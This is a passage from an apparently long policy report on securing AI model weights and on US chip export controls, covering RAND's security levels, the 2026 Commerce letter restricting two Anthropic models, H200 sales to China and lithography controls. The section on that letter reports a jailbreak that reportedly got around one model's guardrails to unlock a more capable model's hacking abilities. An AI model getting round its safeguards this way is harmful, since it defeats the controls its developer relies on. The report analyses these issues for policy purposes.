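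8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. If the hardware let out only a million bits a second, the same theft would take 93 days, and someone might notice.

### The five levels

Sella Nevo and his co-authors interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six were government national security staff. They listed 38 ways to get at weights, in nine classes:

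- running unauthorized code
- misusing existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching isolated networks or data
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

For most of the 38, they found evidence that someone had succeeded with the method in a real attack.

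They then asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each of five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They placed a defense against a method in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that method. Eight of the methods were probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a company that worried only about criminals might never have considered them.

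| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
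| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The layers show how much harder each step is than the one before. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through any one layer and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is 0.3^n, which is 9 percent for two layers, 0.8 percent for four and less than 0.01 percent for eight. The hard part is making the layers independent, because one bribed administrator or compromised supplier might open several layers at once.

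RAND thought developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. These included keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, setting up programs against insider threats, and hiring outsiders to attack the developers' defenses. Confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them, was also on the urgent list but was harder to carry out. By March 2025, Nvidia's latest chips offered it for a rack of servers, but not robustly enough for an entire cluster, according to the Institute for Progress (2025).

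Other measures might take around five years: physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, special hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights, and isolated networks for training and research. RAND recommended starting on them soon, since it was unclear whether companies would do so unprompted. It also said that reaching SL5 would probably need help from the national security community.

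The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would already stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a leading state that was determined to get in. This is hard to settle with evidence because most attacks by the best-resourced states never become public. SL5 is therefore a best guess at what would work, and RAND claimed only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these attacks.

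### Who paid for the study

RAND credits "gifts from RAND supporters" for funding its report but names no donor. Open Philanthropy is a likely one. In April 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million, partly for a research fund on emerging technology and security, according to Good Ventures. Jason Matheny, who decided how to spend the money, co-wrote an interim version of the weights study that year. But the description of the gift does not mention the study.

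There were also personal ties. RAND thanked Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, and others for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. One of the two peer reviewers came from CNAS, another grantee. Jeff Alstott, who had circulated the proposal for licensing AI developers, was a co-author. These ties make it more likely that the donor knew and cared about the work, but they don't show that the donor paid for it or changed any of its recommendations.

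RAND's funding statement for a sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, is somewhat fuller. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) credit income from operations as well as philanthropic gifts and grants, refer readers to a list of donors to their center, and state that donors have no influence over findings. Because the list covers the whole center, it doesn't show which donor paid for which study.

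### What developers did with the levels

RAND designed the levels to fit into policies that developers were already writing. Anthropic had published one in September 2023 and OpenAI in December, each matching safety measures to a model's capabilities and risks. RAND thought such policies lacked concrete plans for security and offered the levels as a rough blueprint.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, recommends security in line with a particular RAND level for each of several dangerous capabilities. Citation by name is the strongest kind of evidence of influence, although this framework is a company's voluntary policy and not a government decision. AI companies also influenced RAND, whose benchmarks drew heavily on interviews with their staff. When a developer's policy resembles the RAND scale, both may therefore simply describe what good security teams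 already believed.

In its March 2025 advice to the Trump administration, the Institute for Progress wrote that AI and computing companies were investing too little to defend their technology against states. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that the measures at the lower security levels were close to industry best practice and that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. Their scale is for protecting research secrets, but it parallels the one for model weights and covers the same attackers. Their assessment is hardly more reassuring, because the second level on either scale isn't designed to stop a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee.

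### A license to export weights

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended export controls to model weights for the first time. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, covered certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers had not published the weights. It used the 10^26 threshold from Biden's 2023 executive order.

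A license requirement can stop a law-abiding developer from copying a model to a data center abroad, but it does not stop theft. The rule therefore also set security requirements for places that store advanced chips, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes. Without them, the government might have approved an export to a friendly country, only for hackers from a third country to steal the weights there.

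The rule resembles two proposals from the funder's circle. In April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser had suggested export controls on models above a set amount of compute, and RAND had argued that model weights were worth guarding from states. Neither resemblance is strong evidence of influence, because by 2025 any official who had spent two years restricting the chips used for training could see that the finished model might also leave the country.

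Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on May 15, 2025, but before then the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce them. The law firm Gibson Dunn had advised clients in January that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate the new administration (Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025)). This prediction looked wrong in May 2025 but considerably more accurate by June 2026.

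### The letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software, and Fable is a version of it with added guardrails for public use. Three days later, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The department uses these letters to notify a single company that it needs a license for particular exports, without issuing a public rule.

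The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The letter, which gave no details of the security concern, came after the government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails that would give it the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5,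 could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Commerce to lift the restrictions (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimizing the problem, but the support of so many outside specialists gives its account some weight.

On June 26, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to a letter described in Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

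| | Muehlhauser's idea, April 2023 | Commerce rule, January 2025 | Commerce letter, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Models above a set amount of compute | Weights of certain advanced closed models | Two named models |
| Use over the internet | Restrict some of it | Not the target | Barred for all foreign nationals without a license |
| Form | A proposal in a blog post | Published rule | Private letter to one company |
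| Outcome | No direct result known | Never enforced | Withdrawn after 18 days |

The letter went much further than the earlier rule by treating the use of a model over the internet as an export, even though the weights never leave the developer's servers. Commerce had said the opposite about cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. Commerce relied on its existing powers to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and to require a license where goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using these powers to restrict all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees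 in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

Muehlhauser had wanted to limit some remote access to stop competitors from copying models, while Commerce was apparently worried about cyberattacks. Nothing connects the letter with his list, and the release of Mythos is a much simpler explanation. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the release had caused "a sea change in Washington". In a 2023 interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo had called it "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years. He was roughly right about the timing, but officials who had seen what Mythos could do did not need a forecast to persuade them.

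Better weight security would not have prevented the June crisis either. Commerce feared what people might do with a model that Anthropic was offering them. RAND's study does not cover the misuse of legitimate access, so a developer could reach SL5 and still release a model whose guardrails fail.

McGuire had worked on the Biden-era controls, which generally exempted foreigners inside the United States because of the effect on business. He supports regulating powerful models but called the result "insane", because Canadians could not use Fable while loopholes still let China obtain chips to build its own models. He wanted a published framework setting out in advance what companies could do. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. The dispute was mostly over procedure and evidence, and much less over whether a government may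 ever keep a model from foreign users.

### Cost and slower research

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought protection impossible unless the number fell to a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND proposes letting researchers work through restricted software that runs experiments on the weights without allowing anyone to copy them. That should settle part of the dispute, though it will frustrate people whose research depends on examining a model's internals in ways the software's designers didn't foresee.

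Limits on outgoing data also provoked heated debate, because a limit low enough to slow a theft may be too low for a popular service. At about four bytes per token, the limit of a million bits a second in the earlier example allows some 31,000 tokens a second across all of a model's users. If a service needed 100 times as much, a thief who could use the whole connection would need 22 hours instead of 93 days. The higher limit would still help, because the theft would crowd out paying customers and someone would notice. But limits protect a model used only inside the company far better than one that serves the public.

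Competition makes the cost of security harder to bear, because a company that spends heavily on it may fall behind one that doesn't, while the harm from a theft would fall largely on the public. The Institute for Progress called this a market failure and proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and power supplies for very large data centers and demand strong security in return. The bargain is attractive because companies badly want faster permits and power. The institute suggested starting from existing federal standards, three of which RAND had already assigned to SL3 or SL4, but warned that these would not be enough against the most sophisticated attackers.

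RAND left developers and governments to decide which models need SL5, based on what a model can do and whether others can already do the same. This makes its proposal easier to accept but leaves the hardest question open. If the strongest protections take five years to build, a company has to commit to them before it knows whether its models will be dangerous enough to justify the expense.

Protecting research secrets would slow researchers even more than protecting weights. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the compute that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a country two years behind in its methods needs

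2^(24/8) = 8 times

as much compute to get the same result. Stealing the methods would be worth as much to it as an eightfold increase in its chips, so a leak could undo a chip control without anyone touching the weights. Unfortunately, a good idea can leak in a conversation at a conference. At the top two levels of the RAND scale for secrets, a company would have to divide its staff into compartments and restrict their travel and communication. Scientists make progress partly by talking to one another, so a laboratory that adopted all this might protect its lead while losing the speed that created it. RAND doesn't claim that the trade is worthwhile, and suggests that a company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its methods.

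### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and RAND agrees that guarding a copy of such a model is pointless. Critics can argue that guarding a closed model also achieves little if an open one can do nearly everything it can. Anthropic made a similar point in June when it objected that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable.

The strength of this objection depends on the gap between the best closed model and the best open one. If open models trail by a year, preventing a theft gives defenders about a year, which they could use to fix the flaws that the closed model finds. That time matters a lot if the model can break into critical systems, but hardly at all if it only writes slightly better emails. The Institute for Progress makes a similar distinction. It wants the government to support open American models, partly because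 governments and researchers can run them on their own machines, while keeping secure any model whose abilities in fields such as cybersecurity or biotechnology strongly favor attackers. But someone has to test a model for such abilities before the developer publishes it, because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

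## What did the United States reverse from 2025, and what remains?

The Trump administration abandoned President Biden's worldwide system of chip licenses, and in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much more powerful chip than the earlier rules allowed. Few of those chips reached mainland China, largely because the Chinese government held them up, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026. By then the United States was tightening its rules again. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries, and Congress was close to banning sales of newer chips to China. The controls on chipmaking tools remained in place.

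### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, the Commerce Department published the diffusion rule, which set license requirements for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan and Britain, could import chips fairly freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Countries in the middle tier, which included everyone else, faced limits on how much computing power they could import, but small orders needed no license, with a cutoff of at least 1,500 H100s.

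Chip companies and some American allies protested. In May 2025, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But it did not formally remove the rule until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For those eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, since some of the text restated older guidance. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the department as having discarded a working rule before it had a replacement.

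### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 limits on chips for China. In April 2025, the Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales, then reversed it in July. In December, it agreed to allow sales of the far more powerful H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*.

The rule that carried out this decision appeared on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review, on several conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026):

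- A company could ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it sold to customers in the United States.
- The exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, to keep the chips away from the military.

The government also charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on their way to China.

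Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS objected that a Chinese buyer could redirect the chips once they were in China, where American officials would struggle to check. Chris McGuire, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security".

### How the chips compare

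The H200 matters much more for training than the H20 does. The comparison below uses Nvidia's specifications and analysts' estimates for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most powerful AI chip at the end of 2025. It assumes that every chip reaches 40 percent of its peak speed in training, which may flatter Huawei, whose software is less mature. The number of chips needed to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, is

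10^26 / (0.4 × operations per second × 10^7).

| | H20 | H200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 148 | 989 | about 780 |
| Score under the US rules | 2,368 | 15,824 | about 12,500 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4.0 | 4.8 | about 3.2 |
| Chips needed for the training run | 169,000 | 25,000 | 32,000 |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 57 | 69 | 46 |

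The last row is about using a finished model. A chip has to read all the model's weights from memory to produce each token, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H20 can read 57 times a second.

The H20 is therefore a poor training chip, but it answers a single user almost as well as the H200 and better than the 910C. A control based on processing speed alone does not account for this ability. The H20's score is less than half the 4,800 limit, and it also passes the density test because its low score is spread over a large piece of silicon.

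An H200's rated speed is only modestly higher than a 910C's. China's bigger problem is getting enough chips. According to Khawam, the 50 percent cap would have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

### Approvals and deliveries

By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The figures come from licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in November. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

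These approvals were large compared with the AI compute China already had. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so 880,000 H200s would have added roughly 45 percent. That number of chips is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China up to that point.

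Tencent alone received permission for 150,000 chips, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. In *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, Eastland and Ford note that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to the list only in June 2026, after the approvals. Nvidia responded that the licenses had taken more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

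Beijing was a bigger obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China than Washington. It told companies not to buy the H20 in 2025, and told them to pause their H200 orders when the United States approved that chip. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July 2026. According to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, China let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number in August under its own licenses, but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland.

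Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but did not explain why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on October 25. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Chinese permission, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

The first two figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost only $4,000, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sales in that quarter, or the count is too high. Either way, China received far fewer chips than the United States had approved.

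### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to do without them. On this view, strict controls drive customers to the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon, and cost American companies revenue they could spend on research. Sales also preserve some leverage, because a country that relies on American chips would be harmed if the United States stopped supplying them.

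In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American controls. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

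The precedent is a reasonable warning, but foreign satellite makers could replace American parts, whereas Chinese chip factories still cannot buy the best tools. The Huawei figures are also ambiguous. By early 2026 the United States was willing to sell H200s, but Beijing was keeping them out, so Chinese policy must explain some of Huawei's growth that year. Earlier American controls probably explain some of it too, because they gave Chinese customers a reason to distrust American supply.

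The argument about research money depends on whether Nvidia has other buyers. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that demand for its newer chips was so strong that the latest export rules would not reduce its total revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies, however, expected those rules to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue the next year. If Kress is right, sales to China add little to what Nvidia can spend on research, though they could matter much more if demand for its other chips fell.

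The policy partly resembles Saif Khan's 2021 plan for CSET, which also favored selling chips to civilian buyers in China. But Khan's plan would have excluded companies that worked with the military, and Commerce seems to have applied a looser test when it approved sales to Tencent.

### The case against selling

Opponents argue that China's AI developers lack chips more than anything else. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, calls China's shortage of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" preventing it from overtaking the United States in AI. In January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist estimated at most a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years, citing the shortage of compute as the main reason. His view is useful evidence because he had no obvious reason to help American advocates of export controls.

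Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains commercially if they have fewer chips, just as Nvidia gains from selling more chips.

Opponents also doubt that sales would make China dependent for long. Beijing reportedly required companies to buy domestic chips alongside imported ones. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media that China was importing chips "to catch up better". If China follows that plan, it will gain computing power from the imports and still replace Nvidia later.

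China's reluctance to accept the H200 is a problem for both sides' arguments. China can hardly become dependent on chips it turns away, and a country desperate for compute would presumably take them. McGuire thought early in 2026 that the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. That explanation is less convincing after most of a year. Chinese companies may have been able to wait because they had other ways to get American compute, such as smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

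### Renting chips in other countries

Since October 2023, American rules had barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rules did not specify whether renting out the chips counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centers there served Chinese customers, which appeared to be legal.

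The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by letting the Commerce Department require a license for remote access to a controlled item, as it does for an export. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, where that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, New York Republican Mike Lawler, told the House that export controls were "only as strong as the weakest link", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed the bill 369–22 on January 12, 2026, after a 51–0 committee vote, but the Senate has not passed it.

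Commerce acted anyway. Its rule of November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide companies headquartered in China, or in other restricted countries, with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is a combined score of 12 million. An H200 scores about 16,000, so that is

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips.

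At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H200s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The limit therefore rules out frontier training but allows smaller projects. A Chinese company might rent 700 chips at each of several sites, but the rule combines the chip counts of data centers that are linked and share work. Splitting the chips across unlinked sites would be much more practical for running finished models than for training, which needs the links.

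The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. Data centers that already serve restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. American cloud companies get no general exemption from this part of the rule.

The legal basis is uncertain, because the rule again departs from Commerce's earlier advice on cloud services. The department had also supported Lawler's bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the department can impose every part of the rule without a new law. The department claims that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, including cases where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's compute, so companies that believed they were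 complying may now have past violations to report.

In its announcement, BIS (2026) unusually stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures but did not specify any.

### The GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH Acts

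Congress first tried to restrict chip sales through the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

The AI OVERWATCH Act goes further. Mast introduced it, and his committee approved it 42–2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present. That version divided chips into two groups:

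| | H200-class chips | More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to China | Possible with a license | Banned for at least two years |
| Role of Congress | 30 days' notice, with a chance to block the sale | None, because Commerce must refuse |
| Existing licenses | Canceled | Canceled |

The bill's procedure for H200-class chips comes from the law on arms sales. Congress can block an arms sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions, and none has ultimately stopped a sale. For the H200, the bill would therefore mostly bring delay and publicity. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said he would have preferred an outright ban, according to Roll Call (2026).

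To guard against another H20, the January text would also require Commerce to refuse any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that reached the processing limits for the H200 group, even if it was weaker than a Blackwell. The H20 itself probably falls below those limits, but the bill's separate limits on memory bandwidth might still cover it.

Sacks publicly agreed with a post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority. Within two days, about a dozen conservative influencers also criticized it in very similar language, and two of them misspelled "AI" in the same way. Nobody has established who organized the posts.

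Support grew in November. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act in the final defense bill, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had failed a year earlier. They also agreed to include the Chip Security Act, on tracking exported chips.

The length of the proposed ban on Blackwell-class sales is unclear. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that would make it permanent, while Eastland reports a minimum of 18 months. The latest version would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The White House had helped write the remote-access provision but had not endorsed the bill by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). None of these provisions had become law by December 4, when Eastland's account appeared.

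### What stands

The administration never approved Blackwell sales to China, which Nvidia had requested, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. It also left in place the controls on chipmaking tools, which the Biden administration had extended in December 2024. That extension also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs. A third measure in the defense bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies to stop selling China more of these tools. Negotiators softened it so that companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

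Enforcement has been less steady. Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a *New York Times* report that Lau and colleagues cite. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. The November rule also requires licenses for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), to the United Arab Emirates under separate terms.

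| Area | In force in early December 2026 | Awaiting Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips; no Blackwell sales approved | AI OVERWATCH Act |
| Chipmaking tools | Controls of 2022 to 2024 | MATCH Act |
| Cloud access | License needed above about 750 H200s | AI OVERWATCH Act; Remote Access Security Act |
| Enforcement | Entity List; licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the UAE, with exceptions | Chip Security Act |

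## What have the foundation-funded groups done since the reversal?

Several of the groups kept arguing for tight controls after the Trump administration loosened them, mostly framing the issue as competition with China. They also paid more attention to chipmaking tools, which China was still buying in large numbers. In 2026 Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's 2021 plan for export controls, launched a think tank, the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS). In its first major report, CTS called for a complete ban on selling China a type of lithography machine that can make AI chips. By early December Congress was close to passing a bill with much the same aim, but members had introduced it five months before the report came out.

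### Arguments for a Republican administration

When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in February 2025, IFP organized its response under six headings: data centers, open-source models, research "moonshots", model evaluation, foreign talent and export controls. None of these was about licensing AI developers or setting compute thresholds. This suggests what IFP thought this White House would listen to. It doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, since RAND's leaders, not IFP, had asked for licensing in 2023.

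IFP presented hardware security as a way to prevent espionage and sabotage and to enforce export controls. It suggested a government prize for tamper-resistant chip enclosures and a pilot data center with very strong security. It also wanted data centers to get priority in buying scarce equipment such as gas turbines. Some of its titles seem written for President Trump, including *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (June 2025) and *How to Implement an Operation Warp Speed for Rare Earths* (October 2025). Operation Warp Speed was his first administration's vaccine program.

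IFP also studied particular sales while the administration was considering them. IFP lists an assessment of selling China the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, published on October 25, 2025. Its *Emerging Technology* lists another, on the H200 and the older H100, published on December 7. The administration agreed to H200 sales that month but never approved Blackwell sales. It is hard to judge IFP's influence from either outcome, because many other people were lobbying on both.

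CNAS researchers criticized the H200 rule. The center's June 2025 smuggling study, co-written by Erich Grunewald, who had written IAPS's first smuggling estimate, recommended that Congress provide whistleblower rewards and a bigger enforcement budget. RAND's July 2026 report was about protecting AI companies' research secrets, a subject that an administration can take up whether or not it sells chips to China. GovAI's role in these disputes is less clear.

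The field is still small. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling study, is IFP's director of emerging technology policy. Khan is a fellow there. IFP says he also advised the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and ChinaTalk reports that he worked in government under both Biden and Trump.

### From chips to chipmaking tools

CSET had returned to the subject of chipmaking tools by July 2025. CSET's *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says* reports that its researchers Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen found notable gains by Chinese companies in some kinds of equipment. The companies remained far behind ASML and Japan's Nikon in lithography, which the researchers called "the critical chokepoint". Fang (2025) summarized the findings in *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says*, writing that China's lithography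 had made little progress in five years despite government support.

In a December 2025 report, CNAS warned about the older chipmaking machines that China could still import. According to TrendForce's account of the report, using them to make advanced chips is slow, wasteful and expensive, but at a large enough scale it could narrow China's compute gap with the United States. The method also takes more energy, but CNAS didn't think that would stop China, which is adding energy capacity about ten times as fast as the United States.

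CTS was adding numbers to an argument that people outside these groups had already made. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes toolmakers supplying China with "vast quantities" of highly capable equipment that the rules did not class as advanced. In *The Lithography Loophole*, an April report for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) predicted that China's existing machines could print millions of high-end chip dies that year.

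In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown, a co-founder of CTS and a former export control official, explained why he cares more about chipmaking tools than chips. If a Chinese company rents American chips abroad, the United States can cut off its access at any time. Once a chip has been exported, the United States can only refuse to send more. If China makes its own chips with its own machines, there is very little anyone else can do. Luke Muehlhauser had singled out the tool controls for a similar reason in 2023.

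### How older machines make AI chips

These machines are the immersion scanners that Khan listed in 2021, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light instead of EUV. The most important model, the NXT:1980i, has a resolution of 38 nanometers, too coarse to print the finest features of a 7 nm chip in one exposure.

A factory can get around this by splitting one layer's pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn, each slightly offset from the last. The machine has to align each exposure with the others to within a few nanometers. Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds to the risk of defects, so the factory makes fewer chips and throws more of them away. Chinese factories use this method to make Huawei's Ascend chips.

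The Dutch government has required licenses for ASML's better immersion machines since September 2023. It extended the requirement to the NXT:1980i a year later but still approves some sales case by case, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026). CTS calls this "a cannonball-sized hole" in the controls.

In their report of September 26, 2026, Brown and Khan estimated that Chinese-owned factories had imported 343 of ASML's immersion machines since 2012, about 270 of them NXT:1980i models. The factories imported about 90 of that model in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for a total of more than $13 billion. The average cost of about $73 million is within the $60 million to $80 million range that Brown gives for a DUV machine.

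CTS wants a ban on all immersion machines because it doesn't think a license can control what happens after delivery. A factory that buys one to make ordinary chips can later upgrade its production line or move the machine. It can also send half-finished wafers to another plant for the difficult steps. Brown and Khan would also restrict spare parts and servicing at China's advanced factories.

Khan has hardened his position on allies. In 2021 he wanted the United States and its allies to restrict tools together or not at all. He and Brown still want Dutch and Japanese cooperation, but if it fails, they suggest that Washington use the foreign direct product rule to restrict those countries' tools itself. This would address Khan's earlier worry about lost sales, because it would stop the foreign suppliers too, but it would do considerable diplomatic damage.

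### The hundredfold projection

If tool exports stopped now, China could be making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTalk's summary of the CTS report. Brown thinks that even if China moved every machine it already has to its most advanced factories and made only AI chips, its output would be about a tenth of America's.

The two figures would fit together if China used only part of its lithography capacity for AI chips. Let s be that share. Then

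gap with the United States = 10 / s.

A hundredfold gap corresponds to s = 0.1, with the other 90 percent of the capacity going to phones, cars, ordinary memory and other products. This is only one way to reconcile the numbers, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on what the Chinese government decides to do with its factories.

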